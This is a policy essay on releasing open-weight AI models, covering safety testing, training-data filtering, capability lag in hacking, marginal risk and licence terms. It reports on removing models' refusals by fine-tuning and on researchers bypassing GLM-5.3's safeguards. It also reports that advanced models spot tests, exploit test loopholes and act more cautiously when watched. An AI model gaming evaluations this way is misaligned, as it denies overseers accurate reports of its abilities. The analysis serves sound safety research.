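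The comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it first appears. Fine-tuned gpt-oss was close to o3, which was below OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology, but in July 2025, a month before the release, OpenAI had already treated a newer model, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" as a precaution. The margin gpt-oss had below the threshold depends on how far below it o3 was, which a set of test scores cannot establish.

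Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that OpenAI measured its model against a baseline that keeps changing. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. Each release raises the baseline, as each stage of GPT-2 did, so Wallace and colleagues recommend looking at absolute risk as well.

A developer can also use the comparison to decide how much testing to do. Tse and colleagues would require the most intensive evaluation, with an outside audit, for an open-weight model that exceeds the best closed ones. They think simplified tests are enough for a model well below that level. This seems sensible, although the developer needs some test results to know which case applies.

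### Outside review and a written decision

Besides working with SecureBio, OpenAI asked for comments from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and from Daniel Kang, a researcher who has studied how AI agents exploit software flaws. OpenAI thanks all three in the study's acknowledgements but does not say what it changed in response, so readers can't tell whether any of them disagreed with the work. OpenAI could easily have published a short list of their recommendations, marked as accepted or declined.

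Tse and colleagues argue that reviewers of an open-weight model need its weights and access to its internal workings, because with chat access alone they cannot try the modifications an attacker would. Reviewers also need to be involved early enough to influence the decision to release the model. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July 2026, three weeks after Z.ai published the weights. It was useful to people deciding whether to use the model but came too late to affect its release.

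Z.ai gave itself more time to test the next version, GLM-5.3. On 14 August it said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of testing and strengthening, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Tse and colleagues, three of whom work at Z.ai, add that selected security partners evaluated the model before anyone else had access. Two weeks is probably enough to run automated tests and fix some refusals, but it is short for training a worst-case version and having outsiders check the result.

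The written decision should state which test result led to which action. Tse and colleagues propose three risk zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for versions altered for harmful purposes, and the developer publishes the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages access, and in the red zone it suspends the release. They also want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change to the training data, training methods, tools the model can use or release method.

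Zhang proposes that developers commit to their attacker profiles before testing, much as medical researchers register a trial before they know the outcome. An independent body would check that the tests matched the profiles and keep a public register of the results. These steps would prevent a developer from dismissing an attacker as unrealistic after seeing a bad score, but they would not establish what score is too high.

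Wallace and colleagues describe their study as one input to a broader judgement that also considered threat models and available safeguards. This is reasonable, but outsiders cannot work out what result would have stopped the release, which is the main gap in OpenAI's record. Z.ai published even less about GLM-5.2, which The Next Web reports was released without a safety framework.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

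If testing reveals a problem, the developer can withhold the weights or try to make the model safer. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that only safeguards inside the weights can accompany a download. People can remove trained refusals cheaply. Özcan and colleagues counted hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards within months of its release. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between models with and without safeguards grows with model size.

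It may be better if the model never learns the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments). They trained one model on all of the text and the others on a version without biology documents that could help someone make a weapon.

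The team filtered the training data in two stages. A program first searched every document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen", and kept those with fewer than two matches, over 90% of the total. A small language model then sorted the rest into documents to keep and documents to remove. In a stricter version, the team skipped the second stage and removed every document the word search caught, about 8% of the main training set. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

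They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted substantially for up to 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) and 300 million tokens, more than ten times better than the safeguards the team had added after training for comparison. Earlier methods had consistently failed within several hundred steps. The filtered models probably held up better because fine-tuning an ordinary model brings back knowledge it already has, whereas an attacker has to teach a filtered model the subject.

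Filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it, such as a document found by a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues got some protection against this from circuit breaking, a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. None of their defences withstood an attacker who combined fine-tuning with supplied information.

The study's models were also tiny compared with current ones such as Kimi K3, and the team stopped training them once they scored 50% on a four-choice biology test, where guessing would score 25%. The test uses harmless knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. It is an open question whether a much larger model could work out the missing material from what remained in its training data.

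OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss gives some reason to doubt that partial filtering works. The company had filtered the training data for hazardous biology and also cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues found that the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had not undergone the same cuts. This does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly all the material on their subject, and a model may learn a subject well from half the usual material. But a developer should not assume that partial filtering gives any protection. OpenAI's worst-case biology model also had a web browser, and filtering protects least against information that a model can look up.

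Hacking may be an even harder case, because much of what an attacker needs to know is ordinary programming knowledge. A developer that filtered it out would remove much of what its customers pay for.

### Making safeguards harder to remove

Other researchers accept that the model will learn dangerous things and try to make its safeguards so resistant to tampering that removing them would take about as much work as training the model again. The results so far have been disappointing. One well-known method is TAR, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues published in 2024. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their experiments because it was expensive and delicate to use, and because two earlier studies had found that it held up poorly against fine-tuning. TAR also made the models write less fluently and do worse on unrelated tasks.

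"Unlearning", or training a finished model to forget selected knowledge, has a similar record. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that it tends to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and that a very small amount of further training on unrelated material can bring it back. Even if the knowledge is gone, a user can supply it in a prompt, as with a filtered model.

The durability of such a safeguard is also easy to overestimate. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) examined the tests themselves and, according to Tse and colleagues' summary, found that common methods can mislead reviewers. A safeguard may hold against the attacks its inventors tried and fail against a slightly different one. People who download a model can try as many attacks as they like, so a developer that relies on tamper resistance should at least have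 people who did not design the safeguard attack it.

A newer idea is to collect dangerous capabilities in a part of the model that the developer can leave out. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, published in July 2026 by researchers at Anthropic and the technology company AE Studio, describes steering selected capabilities into separate modules during the original training. The developer could then publish the weights without, for example, the advanced virology module and keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted users. With filtering, the developer would have to train two models to get the same result.

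Anthropic calls the work promising, though as a co-author it is not a neutral judge. Tse and colleagues note that the researchers have shown it to work only at small scale. Like a filtered model, the published part could presumably still use dangerous information that someone supplied. Its protection would also depend on how completely the training had separated the abilities, which is hard to check in a large model.

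Filtering has the best evidence of these approaches. Tse and colleagues call it one of the most durable defences currently available, but they recommend combining it with others. A developer using any of these approaches still needs to run a worst-case test to find out whether the safeguard works.

### How tests mislead

A model can do badly on a test because of poor elicitation, the researchers' term for drawing out a model's full ability. Small differences in elicitation can matter. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics without a special prompt supplied by Z.ai, the scores were 5 to 10% lower. Zhang cites research by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models succeeded at more hacking tasks when they could generate more text while working, so earlier tests with tight limits had underestimated what a patient attacker could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they ran gpt-oss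 with fairly simple software, although other researchers had got better results by having a model delegate parts of a task to copies of itself.

Even a thorough test can become out of date, because people keep improving the software around a model after its release. For example, gpt-oss failed many hacking tasks because it planned poorly and used tools clumsily, and better software may partly correct these weaknesses. A developer that repeats the test later can still tighten access to a hosted model, but if the model is open-weight, it can only apply the result to its next release.

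Most tests also don't measure how much a model helps a person do harm, which is what people are worried about. OpenAI, for example, scored gpt-oss on questions and puzzles. Some researchers measure the effect on people directly by giving one group access to AI and another only an internet search. In a March 2026 trial that Zhang describes, novices with several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices without them. Such trials are slow and expensive, and their results depend on who takes part and for how long. They also stop well short of anyone making a pathogen, so the results still need interpretation.

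Tse and colleagues report that advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A model that behaves more cautiously when it detects a test will look safer than it is. Worst-case fine-tuning trains the model to do as well as it can, which should reduce this problem but is unlikely to eliminate it.

All these errors can also make a closed model look safer than it is. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the research institute Mila, told a Canadian parliamentary committee in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month Anthropic said that even after extensive testing it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could release the model with that doubt unresolved and keep watching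 how people used it, but a developer about to publish weights has to decide beforehand how much doubt it will accept.

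## Deciding whether to publish

Tests can show a developer what its model is able to do, but the developer still has to judge how much harm publishing the weights would add. Researchers call this addition the marginal risk of a release:

*marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it*

The marginal risk of publishing a model is the expected harm if it is published minus the expected harm if it isn't. Expected harm is the sum of the damage from each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. Both estimates take into account everything people can already use, such as search engines, hacking tools and other models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack causing $1 billion in damage has a 2% chance of happening in any year, and that publishing a model would raise the chance to 2.5%. Expected harm would rise from $20 million to $25 million a year, so the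 marginal risk would be $5 million a year. Nobody can estimate such probabilities precisely, but the calculation shows that the evidence that matters is about what a model adds to existing tools. For example, a model that gives accurate facts about a dangerous virus adds no marginal risk by doing so if the same facts are already on Wikipedia.

The result also depends on what the developer would do instead of publishing. If it would keep the model to itself, all the misuse that follows a release counts as harm from publishing. If it would sell hosted access, some people would get past the filters and misuse the model anyway, so publishing adds only the harm that the hosted controls would have prevented.

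### Six steps, applied to flaws in software

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out six steps for estimating marginal risk, adapted from computer security. One threat it examines is the use of models to find flaws in software. Models have since become much better at this, so the example is useful for seeing how an estimate of marginal risk can change.

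1. Identify the threat and who is behind it. Kapoor and colleagues named individual hackers, small groups and states. By 2026 an analyst would also have to separate finding a flaw from building a working attack on it, known as an exploit. In Z.ai's own tests, its model GLM-5.3 beat the best American models it was compared with at finding known flaws but trailed two of them at building exploits, as Axios reported.
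2. Estimate the risk that exists without open-weight models. Attackers have long had fuzzers, programs that feed a piece of software unusual input until something breaks, and free toolkits such as Metasploit. They also need only one flaw, while defenders have to worry about all of them.
3. List the existing defences. Organisations put several layers of protection around a system so that one flaw does not expose everything. They search their own code, and many pay outsiders who report flaws to them.
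4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which a malicious user had successfully automated the search for flaws with one. They also doubted that closed models were much safer here, because a provider cannot easily tell an attacker looking for flaws from an engineer doing the same.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk. Defenders can use the same models, for instance to make fuzzers cover more of a program, and they have better access to their own systems than an attacker does.
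6. State the assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better tools than attackers and would invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. That was reasonable in 2024, but newer evidence casts doubt on the assumptions in the last step. Anthropic researchers reported in September 2026 that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, could build complete exploits by itself. A test result does not show how many extra attacks will follow, but it is no longer safe to assume that the marginal risk is low for this threat.

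Kapoor and colleagues reached a very different answer when they applied the same steps to sexual images of real people made without their consent. They judged the marginal risk considerable and the defences weak. Image-editing software had made such images possible for years, but users could fine-tune an open-weight image model to depict a particular person and then share it with people who had no special skill. Many of these models ran on a phone or laptop. Because the answer can differ this much between threats, a developer has to assess each one separately.

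They also applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. None of the six was enough by itself to show that open-weight models increased the risk, though this did not make the studies wrong.

A developer that completes all six steps still has to decide whether to publish, because the framework provides no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release or to count what people lose if the developer withholds the model. It also leaves out dangers nobody has thought of yet, which matter more when a release is permanent.

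### Small additions and a large total

Small increases can add up across developers, as they did across the stages of GPT-2's release. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Expected harm from one kind of attack starts at 100 units a year, and six developers publish in turn, each adding 4 units. One possible rule allows any release that adds no more than 5 units to the current level. Another allows a release only if the total stays at or below 115.

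| Release | Harm before | Harm after | Allowed if it may add up to 5? | Allowed if the total may reach 115? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 104 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 104 | 108 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 108 | 112 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 112 | 116 | Yes | No |
| 5 | 116 | 120 | Yes | No |
| 6 | 120 | 124 | Yes | No |

All six developers publish under the moving baseline, and harm rises by 24 units without anyone breaking the rule. The fixed limit stops releases after the third, when harm has reached 112 units.

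The real baseline can change quickly. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when Z.ai published it in June 2026. Kimi K3, which CAISI found to be stronger, followed in July, and GLM-5.3 had overtaken both by September. A developer that made its comparison in June and published in September would have faced a much easier standard by the time it published.

The fourth developer in the example could fairly reply that a fixed limit would make it give up a great deal to prevent very little harm. If a rival will publish an equally capable model three months later regardless, holding back would prevent 4 units of harm a year for a quarter of a year, which is 1 unit. The developer would lose the whole commercial value of being first.

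This reply is correct about the effect of a single decision, but it depends on a forecast that the developer has an interest in believing. The rival may be making the same forecast about the developer, and then each publishes because it expects the other to. If the rival responded to the developer's holding back by also waiting a year, the delay would prevent 4 units. Even a three-month delay may be worthwhile if defenders use the time.

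The example also assumes that defences do not improve and that harms add up. But companies fix flaws, and attackers often replace an old model with a new one instead of using both. The true total could be well below 124, so someone has to measure it again from time to time.

A fixed threshold, such as the "High" level in OpenAI's safety policy, limits this gradual rise and gives outsiders something to check. But someone has to choose the level with little evidence, and the threshold protects less once other public models have passed it. A moving baseline measures what one developer's choice would change, but it can let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone.

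A developer could report how much its model adds to today's baseline and how much it adds to a baseline frozen at some earlier date. The sixth developer in the example would then report 4 over today's baseline and 24 over the frozen one. This would take little extra work, because the developer needs most of the same test results for either figure.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

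To estimate marginal risk, a developer needs to know what others can already do and how soon a rival is likely to catch up. The usual measure is the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it.

For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. Some tasks were suitable for a data analyst with little knowledge of security, and others for specialists with over ten years' experience. AISI then compared the release dates of open-weight and closed models with similar results. It found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro was level with Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

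A longer test used a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. Together, the two tests give AISI's range of four to seven months for the lag, compared with the six to ten months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

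AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task. The networks had no active defenders, so a model that gets through one might still fail against a well-protected company. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

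In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and put it about eight months behind the leading American models. Its method comes from school examinations. Each model gets an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and the chance of success depends on the difference between them:

*chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))*

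CAISI finds the ability scores that best fit the results, then checks when an American model first reached the same ability. On its scale, every 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

DeepSeek's own results were more favorable. CAISI interpreted them as putting the model level with closed models released about two months earlier. DeepSeek itself estimated a longer lag of three to six months, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* noted.

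Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. On a public set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% and Opus 4.6 scored 92%. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room for a gap. On an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Private tests are also harder to prepare for. CAISI's figure is the more trustworthy of the two because CAISI committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, but it still depends on giving all five subjects equal weight.

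How far a model appears to lag behind others depends on the skill tested, even when the same organization does the testing. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, but similar in hacking to Opus 4.6, released only four months earlier. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, had placed it between two later Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, in coding.

A lag in months can also hide the size of a gap. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in hacking, but it scored only 21% of the available marks on CAISI's test of building exploits for Chrome. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and offered only to selected organisations, scored 57%. AISI warned that it could not predict from its own figures whether open-weight models would repeat that jump.

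On 29 September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 was strong at building exploits from start to finish without human help. Anthropic had described its Mythos Preview as the first model able to do this. The researchers also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and benefits from the comparison, but CAISI had also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

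The model was further behind on other measurements. Barry, of the research group Epoch AI, combined several hacking tests into one index and found GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The security firm Irregular ran 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, which was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model but short of the leaders, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

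These results are compatible if GLM-5.3 is unusually good at one part of hacking. Z.ai had trained it specifically to find flaws, and a strength in one task has little effect on an average over many. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee and a second congressional committee wrote that the assumption of a safe six-month lead no longer held in cybersecurity. That warning is fair for particular abilities but, given Barry's index, too strong for hacking in general.

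| Open-weight model | Measured by | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Reasoning and work as an agent | 3–6 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five subjects combined | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | All subjects combined | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
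| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated networks | Nearly 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Index of hacking tests | 6–7 months |

Price matters as well, because an attacker with a cheap model can afford more attempts. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, AISI found that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one Claude run, an attacker could make about 70 runs with DeepSeek, although each would probably get less far.

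These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and the closed models in the comparison were large and several months old. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model of similar ability, and found a much smaller price advantage. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% more. Open-weight models are often cheaper, but a saving of 98% is not typical.

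### What defenders can do with the time

While only closed models have a new hacking ability, defenders can use those models to find flaws before attackers have anything comparable. Anthropic tried this with Mythos Preview in a programme called Project Glasswing. The company gave members $100 million worth of access to the model and donated $4 million to organisations that maintain open-source software, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Fasano and colleagues report that participants had found more than 10,000 flaws in important software by late September.

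After a flaw is found, somebody has to confirm it, write a fix, check that the fix breaks nothing else and send it out, and then users have to install it. When Anthropic announced the programme, 99% of the serious flaws that Mythos Preview had found still needed fixing. A model can produce reports far faster than a few volunteers can deal with them, so several months' notice may protect a large company but do little for a hospital with old equipment.

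Defenders also have less time to prepare than the measured lag. This time starts when they get access to the closed model and ends when attackers can run an open-weight model good enough for their intended attack, which may happen before that model matches the closed one on average. Organisations outside a programme like Glasswing can still follow the advice of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which AISI repeats, to get basic security right and use AI in defence. AISI's figures apply only to hacking, and it cautions against using them to draw conclusions about other dangers.

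A developer of an open-weight model can extend this lag by delaying release. A two-week delay adds little to a lag of several months unless the maintainers of the most exposed software have access to the model and use those weeks to fix the flaws it finds.

### Decisions to hold back

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced two delays of gpt-oss on X. On 10 June 2025 he moved the release from June to later in the summer, writing that the research team had achieved something unexpected that needed more time. On 11 July, a week before the rescheduled launch, he postponed it again without naming a date, so that OpenAI could run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. OpenAI released the model on 5 August.

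Of OpenAI's delays, only the one in July was about safety, and it lasted 25 days. Outsiders cannot tell whether anything the company learned in that time changed the model or nearly stopped the release.

In August 2026, Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no Chinese developer that had previously given safety publicly as its reason for holding back weights. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the refusal training could be released with the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the model under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Fasano and colleagues got past the safeguards easily, so the delay probably helped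 the security partners who had early access more than it improved the safety of the published model.

Meta, known in AI for its downloadable Llama models, kept the weights of Muse Spark private when it launched the model in April 2026. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rated the model "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. Muse Spark was much better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory work, and Meta could not rule out that the model would substantially help someone carry out an attack. Meta lowered the rating to "moderate or lower" because its own service would refuse dangerous requests, detect persistent misuse and watch for suspicious patterns over time.

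That judgement covers only hosted use. Meta did not test what a malicious user could do by fine-tuning Muse Spark, because it assumed that users would not have the weights. The monitoring and refusals would not prevent misuse of a downloaded copy, so the relevant rating for an open release is closer to "high risk", and by Meta's own reasoning the model was not ready for one.

The case for publishing Muse Spark's weights would have looked stronger if Meta had compared the model only with those already public, instead of applying a stricter fixed threshold. Meta tested Muse Spark and three unnamed open-weight models on the difficult stages of a real attack, such as acquiring and producing a dangerous agent. For biological threats, Muse Spark scored 50% and the best open-weight model 56%. They tied at 92% on the practical side of carrying out an attack, and Muse Spark led by 67% to 53% on chemical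 threats. On these scores, publishing the weights might have seemed to add little risk outside chemistry, although fine-tuning could have changed the results.

Meta did publish a smaller related model, Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion weights. It can run on a single graphics processor, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2*. The National CIO Review's *Meta Expands Its Open-Weight AI Push* reports that Meta also plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, a later version of the model it had kept private. In the April report, Meta promised further assessments for versions with a different risk profile. Its assessment of Muse Spark 1.2 should include the malicious fine-tuning tests that it left out the first time.

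## Moving from research use to commercial use

In October 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a version of the model it had kept private in April. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes extra safety training and a passing result under the company's own framework, but Meta had not yet published the full evaluation report. A new licence with "limited commercial terms" lets many developers use the model for free. Since anyone can download the weights, these terms mainly matter to people who want to build a business on the model openly.

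A licence is permission from the owner of a work to use, copy or change it, usually on conditions. A model file runs just as well for someone who ignores those conditions. To enforce them, the developer has to discover the breach, identify the person responsible and, if a letter doesn't help, sue in a country whose courts have authority over that person. Even then it might lose, because it is unsettled whether copyright covers weights. Training software produces them automatically, and copyright usually requires a human author. Without copyright, the developer would have to rely on contract law, and somebody who got the file from a friend may never have agreed to a contract.

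### The main kinds of licence

| Kind | Examples | What it permits | What it forbids or requires | Where enforcement is realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research-only | OPT, LLaMA | Study and non-commercial experiments | No business use | Companies that sell products openly |
| Custom commercial | Llama 2, Kimi K3 | Most business use | Separate agreement for very large users or certain trades | Large companies and model hosts |
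| Use-restricted | Stable Diffusion, early Gemma | Research and business use | No use for listed harmful purposes | Companies with lawyers, and hosts that can close accounts |
| Permissive | DeepSeek R1 (MIT), gpt-oss (Apache 2.0) | Almost anything, including sale | Copyright notice must stay with copies | Little to enforce |

Some licences belong to two of these kinds. The Llama 2 licence, for example, has both a condition for very large companies and a list of banned uses.

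The two common permissive licences, MIT and Apache 2.0, come from ordinary software. MIT is a few sentences long. Apache 2.0 adds a licence to any patents the developer holds on the work and requires users to mark the files they change. Company lawyers already know both but must read each custom licence from scratch. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) gives "well-understood terms" as a benefit of moving the Gemma family to Apache 2.0. In the EU, the choice of licence also affects the developer's legal duties.

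Google's older terms were much more demanding. Anyone who uses one of the earlier Gemma models accepts the *Gemma Terms of Use*, even if they use it through somebody else's service. Willison (2024) noticed that users also had to make "reasonable efforts" to run the latest version, and found similar wording in the licence for Stable Diffusion. A developer cannot recall a faulty model, and such a clause is an attempt to solve that problem by contract. Willison disliked the requirement because people often run their own copy so that an update will not break prompts they have tested. Google would also have had no practical way of knowing which version a private user was running.

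### Meta's terms, from LLaMA to Llama 4

Meta licensed the first LLaMA for research only. After its weights leaked, hobbyists could run the model, but a start-up that built a product on it would have had to hide that it had done so from its customers and investors. SK Telecom's *Llama 2 Community License Guide* explains that Llama 2, released in July 2023, was the first version to allow commercial use.

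Llama 2's licence allowed commercial use, but companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for a separate licence, which it could grant or refuse "in its sole discretion". Few companies were that large, and Fortune (2023) described the clause as a move to lock out rivals. It applied only to companies that had passed the limit in the month before Llama 2 came out, so a start-up that grew past it later could keep using the model. Meta kept the clause in the 2024 licence for Llama 3.2 but counted users as of that version's release date. A company that passed the limit between the two releases could therefore keep using Llama 2 but needed permission for Llama 3.2.

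Llama 2's licence also prohibited using the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model, which ruled out distilling it into a competitor's model. Meta relaxed the rule with Llama 3.1, allowing such use if the resulting model's name began with "Llama". The licence's acceptable-use policy banned purposes such as violence, fraud and weapons development.

With Llama 3.2, Meta also began to deny people living in the EU, and companies with their main place of business there, a licence for models that could process images. It had blamed the unpredictability of European regulation. In 2025 the exclusion covered all of Llama 4, because every model in that generation could process images. People in the EU could still use products others had built with the models, so an American company could sell a Llama 4 product in Germany, but a German competitor had no licence to build one.

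### DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss

DeepSeek wrote its own licence for its V3 model but released R1, its reasoning model, under the MIT licence in January 2025. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) credits this change with leading many Chinese developers to adopt MIT or Apache 2.0 that year. DeepSeek explicitly allowed people to use R1 for distillation, which Meta's early licences had prohibited. It also published smaller models made by training Llama and Qwen models on R1's outputs. The Llama-based ones stayed under Meta's licence because DeepSeek had no right to waive Meta's terms.

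OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0 that August and, in a short usage policy, asked users to obey the law. A company can use gpt-oss to train a competing model, although OpenAI's terms for its closed models restrict this. For most businesses, the terms of gpt-oss and R1 differ little in practice. But OpenAI had run a worst-case fine-tuning test on gpt-oss, while DeepSeek released R1 without publishing one. A permissive licence is therefore very weak evidence of how carefully a developer tested its model.

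### The tighter Chinese licences of 2026

Moonshot's terms for its Kimi models became stricter within a year. As Willison describes, the July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 was MIT with one added rule, which required any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* keeps that rule and adds one for companies that sell access to language models. If such a company and its affiliates together have revenue above $20 million in any 12 months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

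The K3 licence defines selling access as letting customers control the model's inputs, settings or training data, for instance through an API. This excludes products that use the model only to power particular features, and services that pass requests on to someone else's servers. Companies of any size can also use K3 internally without an agreement.

Other Chinese developers have drawn the line in different places.

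| Model | Who needs the developer's approval | Revenue threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Companies selling model access | $20 million in 12 months, including affiliates |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Companies selling model access or coding assistants | $50 million a year |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Companies selling model access, or coding or office assistants | None |
| MiniMax M3 | Any business using the model in its products | $20 million a year from those products |
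| GLM-5.3 | Companies selling model access | $10 billion in 12 months, including affiliates |

*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* gives the terms for Qwen3.8-Max. Qwen's licence for the smaller Flash-Next requires permission to sell a coding assistant regardless of revenue, so even two people selling one would need it. Alibaba probably singled out coding assistants because it sells them itself.

MiniMax asks smaller businesses only to send a one-time notice by email and display "Built with MiniMax M3". These terms are looser than those for the earlier M2.7, which, according to ScanCode LicenseDB, prohibited all commercial use without written permission.

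*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists GLM-5.3's licence as MIT, but Brand and Lambert quote a custom clause under which the largest hosts must pass a security review by Z.ai. They point out that the licence does not define "affiliates" in English, but the term in the Chinese version has a legal definition in China.

### A company choosing between three models

Suppose a company sells contract-checking software to law firms. It has 400,000 monthly users and revenue of $60 million a year, or $5 million a month. It wants to run GLM-5.2 (released under the MIT license), Kimi K3 or MiniMax M3 on its own servers.

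With GLM-5.2, the company only has to keep the copyright notice on any copies of the weights it passes on. K3 is almost as easy, because the company would use the model to power features in a finished product, which doesn't count as selling model access, and it is far below both thresholds for displaying the name. It can start without paying or notifying Moonshot.

MiniMax M3 would take longer because the software earns more than $20 million a year, so the company would first need written permission, on terms set by MiniMax. The licence also bans support for "any military purpose". If one of the law firms represents an arms manufacturer, someone would have to decide whether checking that client's contracts counts as such support.

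Suppose that a year later the company starts selling an API that lets other software firms send their own prompts to GLM-5.2. The MIT licence allows this. But if the company had chosen K3 for its contract software, it would now need Moonshot's agreement for any commercial use of K3, on a literal reading of the K3 licence, because it sells access to a language model and has revenue above $20 million. That includes the contract software, even though the API runs a different model. The same would happen if a large cloud company bought the business, since the licence counts affiliates.

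The company could avoid the agreement by using K3 through a host that Moonshot has certified, but then it would be sending its clients' contracts to another company. If GLM-5.2 is good enough at checking contracts, it is the safer choice for a company whose plans may change.

### Why developers open up and why they tighten

Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later models, according to the newsletter Interconnected. Programmers in the United States gradually adopted these because they were cheap and worked well, and the attention helped Moonshot with customers and investors. A research-only licence would have prevented much of this, because programmers could not have used the models at work.

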